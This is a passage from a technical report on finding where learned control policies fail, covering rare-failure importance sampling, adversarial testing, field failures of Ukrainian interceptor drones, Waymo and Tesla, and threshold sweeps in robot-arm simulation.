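The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose there is a second difficult group, just as rare and just as dangerous, and the tester has mistaken it for ordinary starts. The true failure rate is then 2 in 100,000. In 1,900 rollouts, the chance of seeing a failure from the second group is only about 1%, so the estimate will almost always be half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 50 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs it once.

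If an opponent can force the policy into the first difficult group, the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Testers seldom know in advance which conditions are dangerous, and a reliable policy fails too rarely for them to find out from its failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead used failures from early in training, when the agent was weaker and failed often. Many of the conditions that defeat the early agent may still be the hardest for the finished one. The team trained a neural network on these early records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

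The method finds failures by drawing many natural starting conditions, running the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent fails. It estimates the failure rate with importance sampling, choosing each condition in proportion to its natural probability multiplied by the square root of its predicted risk. If one condition is four times as risky as another, its sampling rate relative to its natural probability is therefore twice as high. The square root gives the least variable estimate when the outcome of each rollout depends partly on chance. Only relative risks matter, so predictions that are all ten times too high don't affect the results.

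Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The starting condition was the track's shape for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. The table gives the number of rollouts needed to find a failure, as a median over five agents, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

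| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor helps much less with estimating the failure rate, because that requires samples from every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first one. The search's speedup in time was also smaller than its reduction in rollouts. For the humanoid, random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times as fast overall.

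The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 rollouts. A random test of the same length would still have a 6.5% chance of missing every failure, and most developers test for much less time than they train. Random testing was also poor at comparing agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had never failed by the end of the random test, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided test picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

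These failures occur well within what most people would call the operating envelope. One agent fell only once in 110,000 rollouts, which would meet almost any required success rate, but it fell about once in 33 from the poses that the search selected. A success curve drawn from averages would not show where such failures are concentrated or how frequent they are there.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to those of its weaker versions. If training has replaced the old weaknesses with new ones, the predictor will pick the wrong conditions. A simpler method in the same study, which replayed every start that had caused a failure during training, is more vulnerable to this problem. For one of the five humanoids it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed from others. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random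 and guided tests side by side and relying on the random test if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing compared with random tests alone.

### Accelerated tests for automated vehicles

Road testing has the same problem on a much larger scale. Uesato and colleagues note that if an acceptable car may crash at most once in 100 million miles, the manufacturer has to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident in it. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) shortens the test by training the surrounding traffic. The simulated drivers learn from records of real driving when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near the car under test. As in importance sampling, the test can be more dangerous than real traffic and still give an unbiased estimate of the natural crash rate.

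These drivers learn almost nothing about causing a crash from most moments on the road, because most are uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept moments such as another driver running a red light, according to Mcity, a vehicle test centre at the University of Michigan. They report that their test environment makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient, so testing that would otherwise take 100 million miles would take between 1,000 and 100,000 miles. They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic around it.

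The crash rate from such a test applies to traffic like that in the driving records, where some drivers were careless but few were trying to cause a crash.

### When a search finds nothing

If a policy completes n random rollouts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 rollouts, the limit is 0.03%. The limit holds for any policy, but only under the distribution of conditions tested.

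A trained attacker that fails to win gives no such limit, because its failure shows only that this attacker, with this algorithm and budget, did not find a weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) calls its own measurement a lower bound on exploitability, since a weaker attacker would make the policy look safer than it is.

In the Go experiments, three of the attackers in the nine-round series did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat. A tester who stopped there might have declared those victims robust, but the last attacker beat all of them, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had become stuck during training and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim.

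According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on simulated humanoid motion, an attacker may stop improving when its reward is the exact negative of the victim's, which is a common arrangement. A victim trained alongside it then becomes robust only to a weak attacker. The paper instead gives the attacker a separate reward for causing falls and other safety failures.

An unsuccessful search is more informative when testers use several attackers. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trained three with different algorithms and took the best result. On every task, two of the attackers reached at least 94% of the third's value, and further training changed the results by less than 1%. These results make a simple training fault less likely, although all three attackers could still miss the same weakness. Testers can also run the same search against a policy with a known weakness. If an attack method can't rediscover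 the ring attack against the original KataGo, its failure against a newer version is weak evidence of robustness.

Proof, unlike this kind of evidence, requires an exact calculation, which is possible only if the game is small enough. For pursuit on a street network, Lu and colleagues calculate the best possible evader, including one that knows the pursuers' next move, and train pursuers against it. This evader may not be the worst opponent for a particular set of pursuers, because it plays well in general rather than exploiting their specific mistakes. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested against an evader that responds optimally to the pursuers' own policy, and report that their pursuers did better than pursuers trained with an established game-playing method.

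A search can also miss failures that occur only under conditions it could not choose. The guided tests of the humanoid varied its starting pose but never the floor, and a simulated search can find only failures that the simulator reproduces. Parashar, Luo and colleagues warn in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) that failures found in a simulator or a similar system often do not transfer to the real one. Their method uses a few tests of the real system to correct the simulator's predictions. It then chooses further tests that are likely to reveal failures and different enough from one another to cover more than one kind of failure.

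## Observations from deployed and field-tested systems

Deployed systems meet conditions that simulators don't reproduce and testers didn't think to try. Their records are harder to interpret than a controlled sweep, because several conditions change at once and often only the failures are counted. Ukraine's interceptor drones, Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's driver assistance have all publicly run into limits, but none of these limits was clearly a failure of learned control.

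### Interceptor drones against jet-powered targets

Russia has launched propeller-driven Shahed attack drones at Ukraine since 2022. They fly at less than 200 km/h, and Ukraine learned to stop them with small interceptor drones that cost about $2,000 each. Moskalenko (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*. A radar team spots the Shahed and a crew launches an interceptor towards it. A human operator then finds the target through the interceptor's camera, closes in from behind, and rams it or sets off a charge beside it. Ukraine's air defence as a whole was stopping about 90% of these drones, with a peak of around 95% according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

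Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites Ukrainian military data showing that launches of drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August. The Kyiv Independent gives top speeds of about 185 km/h for the propeller-driven Geran-2 (the Russian name for the Shahed-136), 500 km/h for the jet-powered Geran-4 and 600 km/h for the Geran-5. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h.

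These speeds are enough to explain why the old method of chasing from behind failed. Moskalenko estimated that an interceptor had to fly only about 30 km/h faster than a propeller-driven Shahed to catch it. With that margin, an interceptor starting 1 km behind catches up in two minutes. A Geran-4 at full speed flies 1.25 times as fast as a 400 km/h interceptor, so the interceptor cannot catch it from behind. The same interceptor could still catch a Geran-4 cruising at 350 km/h, a speed reported by Defense News. This fits the account of a commander of an interceptor company, who told Reuters that his crews could sometimes hit certain jets when they slowed down to manoeuvre. He also warned that Russia was refining onboard systems that detect an approaching object and automatically accelerate the drone.

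Faster drones can cut the reaction time of gun crews on the ground from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. That is a tenfold reduction for a target about three times as fast. A fixed delay could explain the difference, because any fixed delay makes the remaining time shrink faster than the target's speed grows. In a hypothetical case where a drone is in view for 4 km and the crew needs 18 seconds to detect it and swing the gun round, the crew has 60 seconds left at 185 km/h, 6 seconds at 600 km/h and none at 800 km/h.

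Ukraine's military tested a new generation of faster interceptors in early July. Two people familiar with the exercise told Reuters that many of the drones were hard to control at speeds sometimes above 400 km/h, and that some crashed into fields and forests. The airframes may have been unstable at that speed, or the pilots may have reacted too slowly. Under the stability condition for a delayed pursuer, a pilot with a total delay of 0.3 seconds, including the video link, loses steady control about 12 metres behind a target at 230 km/h and about 21 metres behind at 400 km/h. Flying the same airframes under an autopilot with a shorter delay would help separate these two possible causes.

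### How much of the guidance is learned

Human pilots still do most of the steering. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди* (2026) reported in August that some drone systems help the operator lock on to a target and hold it. Hürriyet Daily News reports that manufacturers are training AI to help guide the chase. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) covers drones and missiles in general. In it, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly toward a match. Another expert in the article expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

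These accounts don't include the share of interceptions that used automated guidance, or whether a network had learned to steer or only to recognize the target, so the Ukrainian figures are not evidence about learned pursuit policies.

Attacking from the front would let an interceptor hit a jet faster than itself. Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told Reuters that automated guidance software and human pilots had both already made successful head-on interceptions. A 400 km/h interceptor and a 500 km/h jet approach each other at 250 metres per second. If the camera detects the jet at 500 metres, the interceptor has two seconds left, compared with a minute in the old tail chase, where the interceptor was 30 km/h faster. A drone industry source told Reuters that head-on attacks would need AI-driven targeting. A learned policy running fifty times a second could correct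 its aim about 100 times in those two seconds, so a head-on attack could well expose a limit in the policy that a tail chase at these speeds never would.

### What the interception rates measure

Ukraine's Air Force publishes monthly counts of the jets it has destroyed. The counts below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepts 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) and two Ministry of Defence of Ukraine releases, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The General Staff's October rates come from Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and its November figures come from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

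| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Jets stopped | Rate for jets | Rate for slower drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 2,850 | 1,460 | about 51% | |
| September | | 1,935 | | |
| October | about 4,100 | 2,688 | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 91% |

The August rate is the least certain, because it divides the Air Force's count of one drone type by Reuters' count of everything within a range of speeds. The number of October launches is an estimate from the other two figures. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* gives the General Staff's three-month average as nearly 60%, which suggests that the September rate was between those of August and October.

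Interception rates vary more on single nights. The Air Force stopped 58 of 74 jet-powered drones (78%) in one night, according to UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones* (2026). It stopped 34 of 52 (65%) on the night of 2 December, according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered* (2026), but that count was preliminary, with up to ten drones still in the air. Even if each drone's outcome were independent of the others, a rate based on 52 drones would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

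These figures cover every means of defence together, so none of them is a success rate for interceptor drones. The nightly figures also count a jammed drone as a success, just like one destroyed by a missile. UA.News reports that fighter aircraft play a key role against the jets. According to Defense News, interceptor drones accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February. By September, Reuters was describing them as almost ineffective against jets. Other weapons took over, so the near-total failure of interceptor drones against jets appears in the national figures only as a drop from about 90% to about 51%.

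The rise from about 51% to 77% also shows how quickly a success rate can change without a change in the target's speed. Ukraine has not disclosed how it achieved the rise. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) calls a reorganised use of interceptor drones a highly likely explanation. This is hard to reconcile with an official forecast in Defense News that jet-powered interceptors would not arrive in the necessary numbers before the end of November. More missiles, more fighter sorties, better jamming or easier weather could also explain the rise.

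Comparing jets with slower drones in the same month removes some of these influences, because both faced the same defence. The gap was 23 points in October and 14 in late November. But the jets differ from the older drones in altitude, navigation and targets as well as in speed. The published figures also group everything from 240 km/h upwards, so they cannot show whether interception falls steeply at a particular speed.

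### Why the opponent changed speed

Members of drone units told Moskalenko that the main reason for Russia's shift was Ukraine's success against the slower drones. A forecast based on the spring's targets would have been wrong because the 90% success rate helped bring about that shift, after which the rate no longer held.

Jet-powered drones cost more and are harder to build than conventional Shaheds, and Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience told The Kyiv Independent that this had reduced the total number of drones launched. In October, 34 of every 100 jets got through, compared with 11 of every 100 conventional Shaheds. If a hit by either does equal damage, jets were roughly the better buy when they cost less than about three times as much as conventional Shaheds. In August, about half of the jets and perhaps a tenth of the slower drones got through, so the break-even price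 was nearer five times that of a conventional Shahed. By late November it had fallen to about two and a half times.

*Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones and roughly 70 other drones escaped interception in that last week. Jets made up almost 60% of the launches and nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

Russia kept using the slow drones because it can vary conditions other than speed. Interceptor operators have to see their target, and low cloud, fog and rain hide it. Ukrainian crews told Moskalenko that Russia appears to choose its launch times and routes to exploit such weather.

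### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and held up other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo published its explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its decision before it proceeds. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. During one larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

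A queue of this kind has a sharp threshold even if every car and staff member performs as usual. Suppose the staff can handle 12 requests a minute. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and handling times, requests take an average of 1/(12 − λ) minutes to be dealt with, including the wait, where λ is the number of requests arriving per minute.

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
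|---|---|
| 6 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 30 seconds |
| 11 | 1 minute |
| 11.9 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | grows without limit |

At 15 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 3 every minute. After an hour, 180 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Waymo's real figures will differ, but the average delay rises in the same way whenever demand approaches capacity.

The threshold depends on both the fleet and the staff who answer its requests. Engineers could test one car at one dark signal thousands of times and find nothing wrong, because staff would always answer promptly. A random sample of ordinary days would be just as misleading, because requests from different cars are nearly independent on those days, while a city-wide outage makes them arrive together.

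The cars' software still affects where the threshold lies. If each car asked for a check half as often, the same staff could support twice as many cars at dark signals. Waymo planned to tell the cars when there is a power cut so that they can proceed more decisively, which would reduce these requests. But with fewer checks, staff would have fewer chances to catch a wrong decision, so the change could reduce delays while letting more errors through. Hiring more staff would also move the threshold, but it would cost more.

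The outage is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the operator itself described it, but it provides little quantitative evidence. The 7,000 crossings do not give a success rate without the number of cars that stalled, and a single event cannot show how delays vary with the size of an outage.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. The system steers, accelerates and brakes using camera images, and a human driver has to supervise it. NHTSA had learned of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. It investigated whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

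In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars. It reported that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that common road conditions had impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. This is not yet a formal finding of a defect.

Stopping distances show why detecting the impairment matters so much. A car travelling at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop. If fog shortens the cameras' useful range to 40 metres, the car cannot stop in time for a stationary object first detected at that range, though it could from 19 m/s. Whether the fog makes driving unsafe therefore depends on the car's speed, and a system that detected its reduced range would slow down enough to stop within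 it. A system that doesn't detect the reduction keeps its speed and becomes unsafe once the range falls below 85 metres, even though it detects nothing abnormal on the road ahead.

Handing control to the driver takes even longer. A driver who needs two seconds to respond travels 58 metres before braking and another 70 while braking, or 128 metres in all. A warning just before the crash would be too late, so a runtime monitor would have to detect that the camera view is fading well before the road is no longer visible in it.

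The crash reports have no matching record of uneventful drives. Full Self-Driving may have passed safely through glare thousands of times for each crash, or drivers may usually have taken over when they saw fog ahead. Without those numbers, nobody can plot the system's success rate against visibility or tell whether it does worse than a human driver in the same glare. The crashes also don't show whether the network had learned too little from bad weather or the cameras had recorded too little for any network to use. NHTSA's account does support the narrower conclusion that, in these crashes, a separate function that should have detected the loss of vision failed or acted too late.

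### Who knew the limits, and who found them

Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that when Ukraine's state technology cluster Brave1 invited companies to develop interceptors in April 2024, it asked for drones that could engage targets flying at speeds of up to 150 km/h and altitudes of up to 1,500 metres. Later interceptors exceeded these requirements, but comparing their top speed with a jet's would have shown in advance that they could not catch one from behind.

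Ukraine also had some warning that the jets were coming. An engineer on an interceptor programme told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's slow introduction of them had given his team time to start modifying its drones. In early June, Ukraine's then commander-in-chief said publicly that Russia planned to raise the jets' share of its strike drones to 50%. Yet *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) concludes that political and military leaders failed to anticipate the change. In UA.News' *Butusow stwierdził, że rozwój obrony przeciwlotniczej na Ukrainie pozostaje w tyle* (2026), Yurii Butusov, who commands a drone company, puts the delay at about a year and says that the defence responds to new weapons only after Russia has begun to use them. The engineer's account is compatible with such a delay, since engineers can have a prototype long before an army has thousands of interceptors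 and the crews to fly them.

Waymo could have calculated its limit from the number of staff it had and an estimate of how often its cars would request help. Its confirmation procedure suited a small fleet, but each added car brought it closer to overload, even though neither the procedure nor the driving had become worse. A power cut, rather than a deliberate attack, revealed how close the fleet had come to that limit.

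Tesla's case is the least settled. Cameras are known to see poorly in glare and fog, but the visibility at which Tesla's system stops being safe is not public, and an outside regulator has had to infer the problem from crashes. The driver is in a worse position than Waymo's staff, who could at least see a queue forming.

Of these discoveries, only the control problems in Ukraine's July exercise came from a deliberate test. The exercise embarrassed the producers, but the drones that crashed were prototypes, and the military learned of their limit before it had to rely on them against an attack.

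## Locating the threshold by testing before deployment

For one shift parameter, a few hundred well-placed rollouts can measure where control fails. Testers run a coarse sweep to find roughly where success drops, concentrate further rollouts there, fit a curve, and report the threshold and transition width with their uncertainties. They also need evidence that the real system's performance drops at the same point as in the simulator or on the test range. Ukraine's July exercise showed that fast interceptors were hard to control, but crashes alone do not measure where control fails.

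### From a coarse sweep to a fitted curve

Testers first choose the shift parameters and a range for each. If the system will face an opponent, the ranges should cover anything the opponent could practicably do, including things it has never done. An interceptor that has so far met only drones flying at 30 m/s might need tests at up to 50 m/s.

Suppose the interceptor's success rate follows a logistic curve with a threshold of 36 m/s and a transition width of 2 m/s, but the testers don't know this. They run 20 rollouts at each of six evenly spaced speeds from 30 to 50 m/s. The most likely result is 20 successes at both 30 and 34 m/s and none at 38 m/s or above.

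After 20 rollouts without a failure, the policy's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 15%, because the 95% upper bound after n such rollouts is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than 1% of the time at 34 m/s, the testers would need about 300 rollouts at that speed without a failure.

A common rule for the second stage is to add rollouts wherever the first stage gave a success rate between 30% and 70%. Here the rule would add none, because the success rate fell from above 70% to below 30% between two adjacent tested speeds. To find cliffs, testers therefore also have to add rollouts between adjacent test points when one has a high success rate and the other a low one.

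Suppose they run 100 rollouts at each of five speeds in the gap. They count 90 successes at 35 m/s, 75 at 35.5, 50 at 36, 25 at 36.5 and 10 at 37. They then fit the logistic curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = (θ − x)/s,

where p is the success rate at speed x, θ is the threshold and s sets the steepness. The transition width is 2·ln(9)·s, or about 4.39s. A computer finds the values of θ and s that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The threshold comes out at 36.0 m/s, with a 95% interval of 35.9 to 36.1, and the width at 2.0 m/s, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.4. Both stages together took 620 rollouts. Spreading the same number evenly between 30 and 50 m/s would make the interval for the threshold about 2.4 times as wide.

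The precision of the threshold estimate depends on the slope of the curve as well as the number of rollouts. Its standard error is the standard error of the measured success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), divided by the slope. In the example, success falls by 55 points per metre per second at the threshold, so the 5-point error from 100 rollouts at 36 m/s gives a standard error of 0.09 m/s. For interceptor A from the first section, which loses only 5 points per metre per second, the standard error would be 1 m/s. Once testers have found a steep cliff, its threshold is therefore easy to measure.

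Rollouts in the 30% to 70% band locate the threshold well but reveal little about the width. On a logistic curve, a rollout at 70% success gives 84% as much information about the threshold as one at 50%, compared with 36% at 90% success and 4% at 99%. Information about the width peaks at success rates of about 8% and 92%, and a rollout at 70% gives only a third of that peak amount. Testers who stay inside the band may therefore know the 50% point precisely but not whether performance drops sharply or gradually around it.

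The fitted curve also gives speeds for stricter requirements, such as 34.7 m/s for 95% success and 32.9 m/s for 99.9%. The 99.9% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve is logistic, because hardly any rollouts took place near that speed. A small rate of lapses would make it wrong. A buyer who needs 99.9% success should ask for direct tests at the relevant speed, with about 3,000 rollouts and no failures.

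### Faster searches and when they mislead

Bisection can find a threshold with fewer settings than a sweep. The tester starts with one speed at which the policy succeeds and one at which it fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half with a success at one end and a failure at the other. Five rounds narrow a gap of 4 m/s to 0.125 m/s. Each round needs enough rollouts to tell whether the success rate is above or below 50%, because a wrong decision discards the half that contains the threshold.

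A staircase, a method that psychologists use to measure perception, changes the speed after every rollout. The speed goes up one step after a success and down one step after a failure, so it hovers around the level at which the agent succeeds half the time. The tester estimates this threshold by averaging the speeds at which the staircase changes direction. To find the threshold for a higher success rate, the tester raises the speed only after several successes in a row. With three in a row, the speed settles where p³ = 0.5, or p is about 79%, which is close enough to be useful to a buyer who requires 80%.

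Both methods assume that success only falls as the parameter rises. That assumption can fail, for example if a pursuer trained against agile targets misses a hovering one. Suppose a policy succeeds against targets flying at 5 to 12 m/s and at 16 to 24 m/s, and fails at all other speeds. A tester who assumes that a stationary target is easy and knows that one at 40 m/s is too fast starts bisecting between 0 and 40:

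| Round | Search from 0 to 40 m/s | Search from 0 to 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20: succeeds | 14: fails |
| 2 | 30: fails | 7: succeeds |
| 3 | 25: fails | 10.5: succeeds |
| 4 | 22.5: succeeds | 12.25: fails |
| Final estimate | 24 | 12 |

The search can put the same policy's threshold at 24 m/s or 12 m/s, depending on where it starts. A buyer who reads the higher figure as "works up to 24 m/s" won't know about the failures between 12 and 16 m/s. Neither search tests speeds below 7 m/s, so both miss the failures below 5 m/s. A sweep in steps of 2 m/s would have found both failing ranges. The logistic curve can also miss failing ranges because it can only rise or only fall, so testers should compare the fitted curve with the measured success rate at every speed.

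Kim's *ROBOGATE* study tested three simulated arms from the same product family, all with suction grippers, on the same kind of pick-and-place task. The arm with a 0.5-metre reach succeeded 9.6% of the time, the 0.85-metre arm 74.3%, and the 1.3-metre arm 61.6%. Kim suggests that the work area lay at the edge of the shortest arm's reach and too close to the base of the longest. Someone who tested only the shortest and longest arms might have concluded that more reach is always better.

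### Searching in several dimensions

Testing a full grid of conditions soon becomes impractical when several of them vary. Testing ten values for each of eight parameters gives 100 million combinations, before repeating any tests.

Level-set estimation reduces the number of tests by choosing each one in light of the results so far. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the success rate under an untested condition from the results under similar ones and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The next test goes where the model is least sure which side of the boundary a condition is on. One scoring rule is

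1.96σ − |μ − 50|,

where μ is the predicted success rate in percent and σ is its standard deviation. A condition with a prediction of 52% and a standard deviation of 3 points scores 3.9. One with a prediction of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points scores 19.2, so the tester runs that one next, even though its prediction is further from 50%.

Cliffs are difficult for this method. The model's predictions depend on an assumption about how quickly the success rate can change between neighbouring conditions, which is normally estimated from the data. If most early results come from wide areas where the success rate is nearly constant, the model may give confident but wrong predictions for a narrow band of failures that no test has sampled. A space-filling first stage and a few random tests later give some protection.

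*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier search of this kind. It looks for boundaries between performance modes, which are distinct kinds of outcome for a simulated vehicle. The search concentrates new simulations where the outcome switches from one mode to another, and a clustering algorithm then groups the scenarios it finds. Scenarios close to a boundary are useful for checking later software versions, because a small change in the vehicle's behaviour is most likely to alter the outcome there. The searches for rare failures described earlier look for individual failures that are likely or damaging, rather than trying to map the whole boundary.

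### The friction boundary in *ROBOGATE*

Kim used a simpler two-stage method on a simulated Franka Panda, a common research arm with a two-finger gripper. A scripted controller had to pick up an object and place it within 3 centimetres of a target in 15 seconds. Kim varied eight conditions: friction, mass, the object's size, shape, centre of mass and placement, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joint positions.

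The first stage had 20,000 exploratory runs, half on the Franka and half on another arm with a suction gripper. Kim spread the runs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. This covers each parameter evenly but can't cover the combinations well. With eight parameters, 10,000 runs are about as dense as a grid with three values per parameter.

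For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, calculated the average success rate in each bin, and kept the bins where that rate was between 30% and 70%. Kim then did another 10,000 runs, all on the Franka, sampling from the remaining ranges, with extra runs for slippery, heavy objects. The whole campaign took less than 14 hours on a single workstation.

The second stage put fewer runs near the boundary than intended. Only 31.1% fell in the 30% to 70% zone, compared with the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling within the same ranges. Averaging one parameter at a time may be the reason. If, at a certain friction, runs with light objects succeed 90% of the time and runs with heavy ones 10%, the average is 50%, although neither kind of object is near its boundary. Choosing pairs of conditions, such as friction and mass together, would avoid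 some of this problem.

Kim then fitted a logistic model to friction and mass, which produced the boundary formula from the first section. For a one-kilogram object, Kim states that the boundary is at a friction coefficient of 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82. At 0.62, the fitted model predicts a success rate of only 39%.

The fitted model shows a gradual change at this boundary rather than a cliff. At half a kilogram, predicted success rises from 18% to 87% as the friction coefficient increases from 0.05 to 1.2, and the transition width of 1.47 is wider than this entire tested range. However, the model averages over the other six conditions, so it may hide steep drops that occur at different frictions for different shapes or placements. Kim reports that in preliminary analysis, success at moderate mass fell from 60% to 10% within a narrow range of friction, which could be such a drop.

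Kim also reports a separate threshold for each parameter. The friction threshold is 0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.55. The mass threshold is 0.42 kilograms, with a much wider interval of 0.10 to 0.75. Success changes slowly with mass, so a small error in the measured success rate becomes a large error in the threshold. The intervals come from bootstrap resampling, which draws a new data set of the same size at random from the recorded runs, recalculates the threshold, and repeats this 1,000 times.

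Using separate thresholds for friction and mass as operating rules is risky. Kim suggests keeping friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kilograms. For an object barely within both limits, the fitted model predicts a success rate of only 33%. The thresholds also mark 50% success, far below the 92% that Kim's deployment test requires. The model predicts that average success reaches 92% within the tested friction range only for objects lighter than about a quarter of a kilogram.

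A second model uses eight of the conditions to predict a run's risk of failure, with moderate accuracy. Its AUC is 0.78, meaning that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful run 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim estimates that even a perfect model would reach only 85% to 90%, because chance affects the outcome of each run.

Adding the second-stage data raised the AUC from 0.754 to 0.780, but this is weak evidence that focused sampling works better than uniform sampling. The model that scored 0.754 used only the first 10,000 Franka runs, so the improvement may come from having twice as much data. A fair comparison would give both methods 20,000 runs and test the resulting models on the same new data.

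The study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about learned policies, because the controller was scripted. Kim, the only author, works for the company AgentAI and has not yet compared the boundary with a real arm. The data do show that a fixed set of test cases can easily miss a boundary. A scripted controller on the same arm passed all 68 scenarios in *ROBOGATE*'s standard test suite, which includes heavy objects and slippery surfaces, but scripted control of that arm succeeded only 33.3% of the time in the exploratory runs.

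### Whether the test bed has the same cliff

Even a precise threshold is misleading if the simulator puts it in the wrong place. Kim tested one version of the robot policy GR00T N1.6 in two simulators. In MuJoCo, where it had trained on LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 97.65% of the time. In Isaac Sim, it failed all 68 scenarios of *ROBOGATE*, so the 3/n rule puts its true success rate there below about 4.4%.

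Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators in lighting, contact physics and object shapes. Some of it may instead come from how Kim connected the policy to Isaac Sim. The policy trained with a front camera and a wrist camera, but the description of the connection mentions a single view. The connection also multiplied the policy's movements by fixed factors, and a wrong factor would make every grasp miss. All 68 failures were missed grasps, and the average run lasted 2.2 seconds, about half as long as the scripted controller's. Six other policies or versions using the same kind of connection also scored zero.

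Kim argues that the scripted controller's success in every scenario shows that the connection worked. But a scripted controller normally reads object positions directly from the simulator, so its success would not test the camera images or the conversion of the policy's commands. To check the conversion, a tester could rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim and replay the commands from a successful MuJoCo run. If the arm still grasped the object, the conversion would be sound, and testers could look for the cause of the failure in the images or the policy.

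The 68 scenarios also differed from LIBERO in their objects, layouts and camera positions. Such changes sharply lowered the scores of similar policies even within one simulator. A score from one test set may therefore not carry over to another, but the comparison does not show how much of the loss comes from the change of simulator.

Some developers now test policies in world models, learned simulators that predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. In *WorldFailBench*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined whether such models reproduce known drops in a policy's success rate. They used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference. Starting from a scene in which a policy succeeded, they changed the position, orientation or size of one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They then selected 60 pairs of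 neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

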